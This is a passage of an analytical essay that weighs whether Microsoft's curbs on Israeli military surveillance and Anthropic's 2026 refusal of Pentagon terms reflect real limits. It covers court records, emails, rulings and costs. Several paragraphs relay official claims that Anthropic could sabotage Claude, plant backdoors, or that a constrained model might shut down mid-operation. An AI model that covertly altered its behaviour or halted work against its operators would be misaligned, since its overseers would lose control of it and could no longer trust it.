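The protests over Israel were longer and angrier. No Azure for Apartheid led them. Former employees founded the group, according to The National (2026). In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at Microsoft's annual conference. In July, 60 investors with $80 million in shares asked Microsoft to review how it watched for misuse of its AI. Protesters occupied Smith's office in late August, and Microsoft fired two employees over it, according to Globes. A month later Smith told staff about the decision, saying "I know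 many of you care about this topic".

The 2025 protests were bigger, but they probably worked more because by August the protesters could point to a term already in the contract, and to leaked documents suggesting that the customer had broken it. The employees who objected to the headsets had wanted Microsoft to adopt a limit it didn't have. In 2025 Microsoft could give way without admitting that staff had any say over its customers, and it could still dismiss people for occupying an office.

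The protests continued because the decision gave the group only part of what it wanted. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* reported that activists demonstrated outside the 2026 developers' conference and demanded that Microsoft cut its ties with Israel.

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, left. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praised the subsidiary's growth and said he was moving on to a new career in technology and AI. Globes reported that he left after an investigation into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about how the defence ministry used Azure, and that several managers responsible for governance had also left. Microsoft declined to comment on the report. If the report is right, Microsoft kept investigating for months after its September announcement had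 brought it good publicity, and looked at other military units as well. That would be better evidence of sincerity than the announcement itself. But Microsoft would also have withheld the information that would best help outsiders understand how the breach lasted so long.

### Enforcement that waited for a leak

In his message to staff, Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". This means that Microsoft's system for checking its customers had not worked. IPJC (2026), an American social justice group, stressed in a shareholder proposal that the newspaper had found the misuse when the company's own human rights checks had not. In December 2025, shareholders had rejected a proposal to assess those checks, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen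 human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026).

Microsoft held the relevant invoices and emails all along. Its first review of company documents found nothing. After reporters identified the unit, the country and the kind of data to look for, a second review found support for the allegations within seven weeks. Local managers may also have withheld information from headquarters, as Globes reported.

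A customer deciding whether to break such a term will care mainly about the chance of exposure. The unit's arrangement ran from 2022 until August 2025. If journalists have a 10% chance each year of uncovering a secret project like this, it has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of staying secret for three years. In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that European human rights laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, but the unit went ahead anyway.

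Relying on the press to expose breaches also makes the supplier's motives harder to judge, because a newspaper report gives even a company that cares only about its image a reason to act. Microsoft's response would be much stronger evidence of a real limit if the company had found a breach itself and given up the revenue before any reporter called.

Microsoft has a respectable reason for not looking at customers' files, since hospitals, banks and governments use Azure partly because it promises not to. Smith told staff that this trust has business value. But a company can't easily promise both that it will never look and that nobody will use its cloud for mass surveillance. In its final report, from June 2026, Microsoft tries to reduce this conflict while keeping its privacy promise. It will review national security contracts more carefully before signing them, revisit its policies when circumstances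 change, and train staff on when to raise concerns, which they can now do anonymously. It will also re-examine how it handles employees' security clearances outside the United States. This could matter a great deal because an employee with a foreign clearance may know what a customer is storing but be forbidden to tell headquarters.

On 7 December 2026, two campaign groups, Ekō and The Rights Forum, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft on the basis of internal documents leaked by a whistleblower, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). The complaint concerns Al Munasseq, an Israeli government app that Palestinians must use to apply for permits to work, get medical care or visit family. The groups say that Microsoft's Dutch servers run some of the app's core functions, and that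 permit holders must send a selfie with their location to prove they have returned to the West Bank, as Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026) reported. They also say the app could track people around the clock, but concede they have not shown that anyone uses it that way.

Microsoft replied that it does not monitor customers' workloads, for data protection reasons, and that all customers must follow its terms. It promised to answer the regulator's questions. European law lets the Dutch authority demand access to the personal data itself, so it doesn't have to rely on invoices.

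## Anthropic and the Pentagon: what the court record shows

Outsiders know how Google and Microsoft staff talked about military customers mainly from leaked documents. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the best evidence comes from the company's lawsuits, which forced the government to file the papers behind its decisions. These include emails between Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, which became public at the end of June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic*). Because the government compiled the record, Anthropic could not select only the emails that make it look good.

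### From the first demand to the ban

In the GenAI.mil talks that began in autumn 2025, the department demanded "all lawful uses" and Anthropic kept its two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita Lin heard one of Anthropic's two cases.

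On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei therefore knew of these threats when he published his refusal on 26 February.

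At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast pointed out that the United States was at war with Iran by the next morning.

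Afterwards, on Monday 2 March, Michael finished a four-page memorandum setting out the risk, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the formal decision. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, dates it to 6 March.

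Lawfare explained that Anthropic filed two cases because the department had invoked two laws. Section 3252 of the military code covers suppliers to national security systems. Section 4713 of the procurement code is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote that the government had never publicly designated a company under Section 3252. The government had publicly used the 2018 Act only once, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and only for intelligence contracts.

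| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it did | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Section 3252 designation | 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from procurement for national security systems | Judge Lin struck it down |
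| Section 4713 designation | 3 March | Excluded Claude from the department's information systems, including when contractors used it there | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

### What Amodei wrote in private

On the main point, Anthropic passes the private-record test. Amodei defended the same two limits to Michael that he later defended in his statement, mostly for the same reasons. He wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

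Amodei's emails were polite and don't read as if he was trying to provoke a public break. On 15 January he sent a detailed explanation of the limits he was proposing and said that Anthropic made its proposals "with tremendous respect and deference" for the department's expertise. He said they were based on what the company knew about how its models behave and fail. A month later he was still trying to clear up misunderstandings, and he emailed Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal language. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces part of that email.

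Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, telling the court that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". But it said this in a declaration written for the lawsuit, which deserves less weight than the emails, where Amodei relied mostly on technical arguments. He may have done so because the technical objection was the real one, or equally because he thought a defence official would be more open to a warning about reliability than to an argument about democracy.

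The match between the emails and the statement should move an outsider only modestly toward believing that Anthropic is constrained. Amodei was writing to the other side in a negotiation, so he had reasons to appear firm and consistent, and a positioner could have written the same emails. But a positioner might also have hinted, at some point in three months, that the limits were open to a better offer, and Lin's account of the emails includes no such hint. Suppose a constrained company would give no such hint 95% of the time and a positioner 60% of the time. The emails then raise the probability that Anthropic is constrained from 0.5 to 0.61. The Google emails about Project Maven were more revealing because colleagues wrote them to each other. No similar messages have emerged from Anthropic's executives about how they planned to handle the Pentagon.

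Anthropic's concessions are slightly better evidence of a real limit. It gave up most of its restrictions, so it evidently wanted the contract. A company looking for an excuse to refuse in public would have had less reason to settle the other disagreements first. However, conceding small points also makes a negotiator look reasonable when it refuses large ones, so a company seeking good publicity might make the same concessions.

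Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic made the same offer in its public refusal, and said Claude would remain available for as long as the department needed it during the change. Anthropic's bargaining power came mainly from Claude being hard to replace, so the offer gave some of that power away. A company bluffing in the hope that the Pentagon would back down would normally try to stay hard to replace. The offer may also have been meant to make punishment less likely, since a government has less reason to retaliate against a supplier that leaves quietly, but it did not prevent punishment.

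### The charge of public relations

Michael's memorandum gave several reasons for treating Anthropic as a national security threat. One was his charge that the company used the talks for "public relations." He added that it had become more hostile in the press while the private talks continued.

Some evidence supports this. In January Amodei published an essay that called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 12 February he gave the New York Times an interview on the same subject. At the time he was negotiating with the Pentagon about these uses, and he must have known that officials would read both. Newspapers also carried accounts of the talks from "people familiar with the matter", some of whom may have worked for Anthropic.

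In the memorandum, only Anthropic's publicity counts as hostile, but officials were also talking to reporters. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published on 15 February, relied on a senior administration official for its report that the department was thinking of cutting ties. News stories had already quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". As the deadline approached, Michael publicly called Amodei a liar with a God complex (Fortune, 2026). In the emails, both men complained about the "noise", and Amodei objected to the remarks of "senior administration officials".

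Wanting public support is also poor evidence of insincerity. A company with a real limit that expects the government to punish it needs allies, and it has to speak publicly to get them. The publicity matters more because, by calling for bright red lines in January, Amodei made it more embarrassing to give them up in February, whether or not he believed in them. His firmness on 26 February is therefore weaker evidence of his convictions than his firmness before the press took an interest. Michael himself later gave the court useful evidence for Anthropic on this point, saying that the company's leaders had talked about their red lines at a meeting on 4 December.

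### An exception by telephone

That meeting also produced the most awkward evidence against Anthropic. Michael wrote in the memorandum that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said nothing in the record shows that Anthropic sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Michael explained in a declaration on 24 March that he was referring to the December meeting, where Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the red lines.

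He was probably describing a conversation that the press had already reported. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael. The two sides have never agreed on what was said, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) described their accounts as "starkly different".

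Michael has also claimed that Anthropic offered exceptions more widely. In remarks quoted by The New American, a conservative magazine, he recalled the company responding to a question about drone swarms with "We'll give you an exception for that." He said he replied that exceptions don't work, because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years.

All of this comes from Michael, who was Anthropic's opponent in the talks and then in court, so his three versions should count as one piece of evidence. Still, he did not invent the story for the lawsuit, since Albergotti's article was published three days before the ban. If Michael's account is roughly right, Anthropic had a rule it was prepared to waive, not a red line in the strict sense.

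How much that matters depends on the exceptions. A company that objects to machines choosing human targets could let Claude help shoot down missiles without contradicting itself. An exception for a drone swarm that attacks people would be much harder to justify. Granting exceptions by telephone would also suit a positioner well, because it could advertise a strict limit and waive it without its customers or staff ever finding out.

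Michael's objection, however, suggests that he took the limit seriously. He turned the arrangement down because he thought Anthropic might say no to a call, or might not answer in time. If he had expected Anthropic to say yes every time, the arrangement would have been little more than an inconvenience for the department. He would have had less reason to fear a refusal if he had thought the limit was only publicity.

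### How close the two sides came

On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about his latest draft. He thanked Amodei for being fast and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He attached new contract language and said he was running out of time. Anthropic received the official notice the same day, apparently some hours later.

AIChief, drawing on Heck's declaration, reported that the two sides were close on the same two issues that the government later presented as a security threat. If that is correct, at least one side had changed its position since 26 February. Either Anthropic's limits were less firm than its public statement suggested, or the department was ready to accept restrictions that it was publicly calling unacceptable, or both.

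The phrase alone doesn't settle this. On the afternoon of the deadline, the department had reportedly agreed to remove some wording Anthropic disliked, but still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans, such as their search histories, movements and card payments. Anthropic refused, and the deal collapsed. Two drafts could be nearly identical and still differ over whether that analysis was allowed. Negotiators also say they are close in order to get a signature. Two days after sending his email, and after Amodei had spoken publicly of productive conversations, Michael posted that there was "no active Department of War negotiation with Anthropic".

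Anthropic wanted to settle. On the evening of 3 March, Amodei told an investor conference that "we're going to try our very best" to resolve the dispute, according to The Information, which also cited a Reuters report that some of the company's investors had contacted the administration to calm things down. A company can want a deal and still have terms it won't accept, but Anthropic had strong reasons to compromise at the time, and a draft was under discussion. The text of a signed agreement would have been better evidence of how firm its limits were than anything Amodei said about them.

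### The memo to staff

On 4 March The Information published a memo that Amodei had sent to Anthropic's employees on 27 February, the day of the ban, just after OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Amodei called the "safety layer" in that agreement "safety theater" and said much of what OpenAI and the department were saying about it was "just straight up lies". He told staff that the department disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, favoured AI regulation, and had held its red lines "with integrity". A remark about "dictator-style praise" caused particular offence, and The Information thought he might have to apologise for it in full.

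The memo's substance matches what Amodei said in public, and its anger suggests that he wasn't choosing his words for reporters. This is mild evidence that his refusal was sincere. But he wrote the memo after he had refused, to employees whose loyalty was one of the things Anthropic stood to gain by refusing. He must also have known that a company-wide memo might leak. An email to one or two colleagues from the previous autumn would be much stronger evidence.

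The memo may have affected the negotiations in a way Amodei didn't intend. After telling his staff that OpenAI's terms were theatre, he would have found it hard to sign similar ones a week later. Promises to employees constrain a chief executive just as promises to customers do, and perhaps more, since employees are better able to judge the contract.

Amodei later apologised for the memo. RoboRhythms' *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake* argues that he gained nothing by apologising, because the Pentagon read the apology and then designated the company anyway. But Hegseth signed the designation the day before the memo leaked. Government lawyers made a similar mistake when they used the memo in court to explain why the department had lost trust in Anthropic. Lin found nothing to suggest that anyone in the department knew of the memo when Hegseth made his decision.

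### Did the government believe its own reason?

Officials also stood to gain from how the dispute looked, and their statements in the record can be compared with their actions in the same way. They said they made the designations because of the risk of sabotage. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation if the company felt the department had crossed its red lines, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

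The department had not seemed worried before. It had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the usage restrictions were in force. No document in the record identifies a supply chain risk from the company before 2 March. Michael's memorandum described one alarming incident, in which Anthropic's leaders had supposedly questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He later explained that an unnamed executive had made a comment to a software vendor. Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the operation, and nobody at the company tried to stop it.

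Hegseth's threats on 24 February are hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. He proposed either to exclude Anthropic as a danger or to force it to keep supplying Claude, but forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software for military systems would increase the danger. Officials were certainly worried about depending on the company, and a buyer that relies heavily on a supplier it distrusts has good reason to be alarmed. Axios reported their concern about losing Claude and quoted the remark that "we need them and we need them now". Michael later recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic was (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

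The government told Lin in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery, whatever the department's contractual rights were. On that view, no contract could have made the company safe, and Michael should not have been trying to sign one. The government therefore cannot consistently defend his email of 4 March by arguing that the risk came from the contract terms and that better terms would have removed it.

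The government then started working with Anthropic on a new project. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials beforehand, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and White House officials discussed how they might collaborate. Around the same time, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were beginning to use Mythos.

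This is weaker evidence about March than it might appear. Lin had suspended the bans on 26 March, so agencies could decide for themselves, and officials may have changed their minds once they saw what Mythos could do. They may also have thought it safer to let Claude's makers look for software flaws than to use Claude in combat. But someone who wanted to harm the United States could do a lot of damage by learning early about flaws in the country's critical software. The government did not explain to Lin why it would share such work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

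The department's account of the danger also changed. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it cannot access a model after delivering it, he wrote only about the risk from future updates. By the summer, government lawyers said that real-time access had never been the department's true concern.

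Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. A less personal explanation fits most of the same facts. The Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept "all lawful purposes", and if the first to refuse had escaped punishment, the other three might have refused as well. Hegseth had also set a deadline and would have lost face by letting it pass. A guest on the Lawfare podcast was asked whether the department was just posturing, since it said it had no plans for the uses Anthropic had ruled out. The guest replied that with this administration one could never exclude it. All of these explanations could hold even if nobody believed that Anthropic would sabotage a weapon.

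### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, holding that the government had retaliated against the company for speech protected by the First Amendment. Anthropic had to prove that it had engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. Lin relied heavily on the officials' words. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance" and virtue-signalling, and Michael had listed hostility in the press among his reasons. The officials had acted the day after Amodei's statement.

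The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm and the private talks had stayed courteous. The government's argument about secret alterations also implied that Anthropic would have been a risk even if it had accepted every term. She thought the evidence showed that Michael was trying to make a deal while Hegseth and Trump were separately preparing a punishment.

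Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by punishing it before giving it a chance to respond. Anthropic could have corrected the misunderstanding about its access to Claude if anyone had asked. She held that section 3252 did not apply, because it concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. She read that as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.

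The department had also skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, and nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had done so. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with the company.

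Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban. She left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues against Lin's decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He agrees that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security", and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a fair point about procurement, but it does less to justify a ban that extended to housing regulators and contractors' private business.

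### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic fared worse in the other case from the start. On 8 April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They held that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued presence in its information systems posed a risk the 2018 Act covers, as Bot Mutiny reported. Katsas took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court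 upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and considered balancing the risks of a new technology to be Hegseth's responsibility.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to agree with the majority, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

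The two courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about what the government had reacted to. Lin thought it was Anthropic's criticism. In April, the D.C. Circuit's judges had already called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation, in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). If the cause was a supplier's refusal to sell on the buyer's terms, this was a procurement dispute, and courts usually leave those to the buyer. Amodei's refusal and criticism came in the same statement, so the two causes are hard to separate. The breadth of the February bans favours Lin's reading of those measures, since the department didn't need to cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies to protect military systems. The section 4713 designation was narrower and easier to defend as a precaution.

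On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by mid-November. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with the rest of the government and with contractors outside those systems.

### Why the rulings leave sincerity open

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic meant what it said. The three-part test that Lin applied does not depend on whether the speaker believes the speech. Even if Amodei had drawn his red lines purely to impress recruits, Anthropic could have won on the same grounds if officials had punished him for talking about them. Lin described the company's reasons at length, but she took them from its emails and declarations, which the government mostly did not contest. Both courts ruled on documents, without a trial where a lawyer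 could have cross-examined Amodei about his motives.

The D.C. Circuit asked whether Hegseth had enough support for his view that Anthropic posed a risk, and a sincere company might well look riskier to him than a cynical one. The government's accusations against Anthropic are therefore hard to reconcile. Michael accused the company of using the talks for publicity, but also of being capable of sabotaging Claude to enforce its limits. Secret sabotage would bring no publicity and would probably destroy the company if anyone discovered it, so a company would not take that risk for a limit it didn't care about. If officials feared sabotage, they must have thought that Anthropic's red lines were more than virtue-signalling.

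## What the refusal cost Anthropic and what it gained

The refusal passes the expected-cost test if Anthropic expected, on 26 February, to lose more than it would gain. At that point Amodei and his colleagues knew about the threats, but not how customers, judges or the public would react. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion in November, but that doesn't show that Anthropic expected in February to lose nothing by refusing.

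### The losses

The direct loss was small. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February, which PRNEWS's *Anthropic Walked the Walk* put at about $14 billion. The General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, also ended a contract that had made Claude available to all three branches, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

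Anthropic stood to lose far more if its private customers became afraid to work with it. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated the damage in a sworn declaration reproduced in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. If customers thought the government had forbidden only using Claude in Pentagon work, hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk. If they feared that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their federal contracts, Rao expected revenue from defence contractors and other companies dependent on the Pentagon to fall by 50–100%. After accounting for how likely each customer was to have this broader fear, he thought the loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

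Rao also worried about investors. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion but still could not pay for its computing from its revenue. If customers left, investors might too, and without their money the company would fall behind and lose more customers. One investor had already told him that the Pentagon was contacting the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that Hegseth's order to contractors, taken literally, would have stopped Nvidia, which supplies the military, from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive.

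Rao was speaking for Anthropic as it sought an emergency order suspending the bans, which it was more likely to get if the harm looked large and irreparable. An oath discourages lies about the past, but a forecast of what nervous customers might do is hard to prove false. A few days before suing, Anthropic had told those customers that the designation plainly covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Both statements could be true, since even a narrow designation can scare customers away. But Anthropic also had a motive for each, because it wanted to reassure its customers and convince the judge that the harm was serious.

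The losses in the court record are modest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that many defence contractors were looking to end their reliance on Claude, and that one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had replaced it in work for the Food and Drug Administration. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Rao's worst case was never fully tested, because Judge Lin suspended the bans after a month.

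### What Hegseth had threatened

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth had threatened most of what followed.

| Measure | Threatened on 24 February? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the Pentagon's business | Yes | The Pentagon began a six-month phase-out |
| Supply chain risk designation | Yes | Hegseth imposed it under two laws |
| Ban on work for other agencies | Yes | Trump ordered it on 27 February |
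| Ban on dealings with military contractors | Partly | Hegseth's order covered "any commercial activity" |
| Forced supply under the Defense Production Act | Yes, as an alternative | The government chose exclusion instead |
| Civil and criminal penalties | No | Trump threatened them if Anthropic hindered the phase-out |
| Export restrictions on new models | No | The Commerce Department imposed them in June and later lifted them |

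The contractor ban was the largest uncertainty. Hegseth had said he would stop Anthropic from partnering with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, which could mean only joint work on defence projects or any purchase at all. That difference roughly accounts for the range in Rao's figures, from hundreds of millions to billions.

Anthropic disabled two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer to comply with the export restrictions on them, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Whether or not officials meant the restrictions as a further reprisal, Anthropic could hardly have predicted them in February, so they shouldn't count towards the losses it expected.

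Executives also had to guess whether Hegseth was bluffing. His threats contradicted each other, and the designation had no public precedent for an American company, as Anthropic pointed out on the day of the ban. Anthropic's lawyers may have advised that a court would block the harshest measures. But officials had publicly said that Anthropic would "pay a price", and had set a deadline. A sensible executive would probably have thought punishment quite likely but not certain.

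### The gains

On 28 February, the day after the ban, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's US store, LightSource reported. A chart position doesn't show how many of the new users stayed or paid. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, the small unit of text a model processes, and a smaller part from subscriptions. If the publicity brought in a million subscribers at $20 a month, they would pay $240 million a year, more than twice the annual value of the Pentagon agreement but under 2% of Anthropic's revenue at the time.

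New users are also worth less to a company that can't serve them. Particle News reported a few months later that demand had strained Anthropic's supply of computing power. If supply was already strained in February, the surge in users was worth less than it looked. Losing the Pentagon work would also have mattered less, because Anthropic could have sold the same computing power to other customers.

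The two limits were probably popular. PRNEWS cites a Morning Consult poll from February in which 70% of Americans said using AI to monitor citizens without a court order violates the Fourth Amendment, and only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. Neither question mentioned Anthropic, so the poll doesn't measure what people thought of the refusal. But it suggests that a company looking for a popular cause could have picked these two limits.

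The effect on hiring is harder to see. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, but a headcount doesn't show why people joined. It also describes a warning to investors that employees who came for the safety mission might leave if they felt the company no longer lived up to it. Losing them would be part of k, the harm of signing.

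### Revenue and valuation

Anthropic was growing very fast before it refused anything. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $9 billion when 2025 ended and had passed $65 billion by July 2026, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. It was about $14 billion in February and $47 billion by the time the company confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.95 billion, although growth had slowed and the company was again making an operating loss, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

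To credit the refusal with any of this growth, one would have to know how fast revenue would have grown without it. The earlier trend depends on the exact date of the February figure. If that figure came two months after the one for the end of 2025, revenue was growing by about 25% a month and five more months at that pace would have taken it to $42 billion in July, at least $23 billion below the actual figure. If it came six weeks after, revenue was growing by about 34% a month and would have reached $61 billion, at least $4 billion below the actual figure.

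Even that extra growth has other explanations. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were on sale by June. LightSource described Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as one of its fastest-growing products, already earning billions a year. A software company choosing a programming assistant probably cares more about how well it writes code than about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Weiss Ratings adds that Anthropic may count some sales through cloud partners at full price while competitors count only their own share, which would make Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison.

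Investors kept backing Anthropic after the dispute, although Rao had feared they would flee. A single funding round raised $65 billion, about as much as Anthropic had raised in total up to March, and valued the company at about $965 billion. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 18 November Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83, above its planned range, in a sale of about $81 billion, the largest ever. Most of Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year was an accounting charge rather than damage from the dispute. The charge, $72.4 billion, arose because notes that Anthropic had issued to investors had become more valuable.

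Lin had struck down the broadest measures before the share sale, so investors never had to value Anthropic as a company that military contractors could not buy from or sell to.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, became public on 26 October. Reuters had seen a draft earlier that month, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports from that draft that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of annual revenue. This fits the small size of the Pentagon agreement. But it is a poor measure of what Anthropic gave up, because agencies had spent months removing Claude and the figure appears to leave out private contractors who use Claude in government work. If Anthropic had signed in February, it might have sold the government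 much more by the end of the year.

Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the ban and the designation. It also warned of serious harm to its reputation however the lawsuits end, and said customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

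Anthropic also treated its opinions as a financial risk. It told investors that its public positions and its executives' statements had attracted "criticism from influential political figures" and might do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It said the results could include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, and it disclosed an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. It said it still expected to keep speaking about AI policy. New shareholders can't easily force the company to be quieter, because the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

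Companies exaggerate differently in a prospectus than in a lawsuit. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention, so companies mention nearly everything. Anthropic's list of risks runs to about 94 pages and includes catastrophe for humanity. The list also includes political backlash, but readers can infer little from that about how likely or expensive the backlash is.

Eight months after the ban, Anthropic still wrote that it "may" suffer material losses. A company risks misleading investors if it describes a loss that has already happened as only possible, so Anthropic had probably not found one big enough to matter to shareholders. Even a $300 million loss might not have been big enough, since it would have taken less than 2% off the company's revenue for the first half of the year. The wording also doesn't show what Anthropic expected in February, before it knew that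 a judge would step in.

### The case that it was posturing

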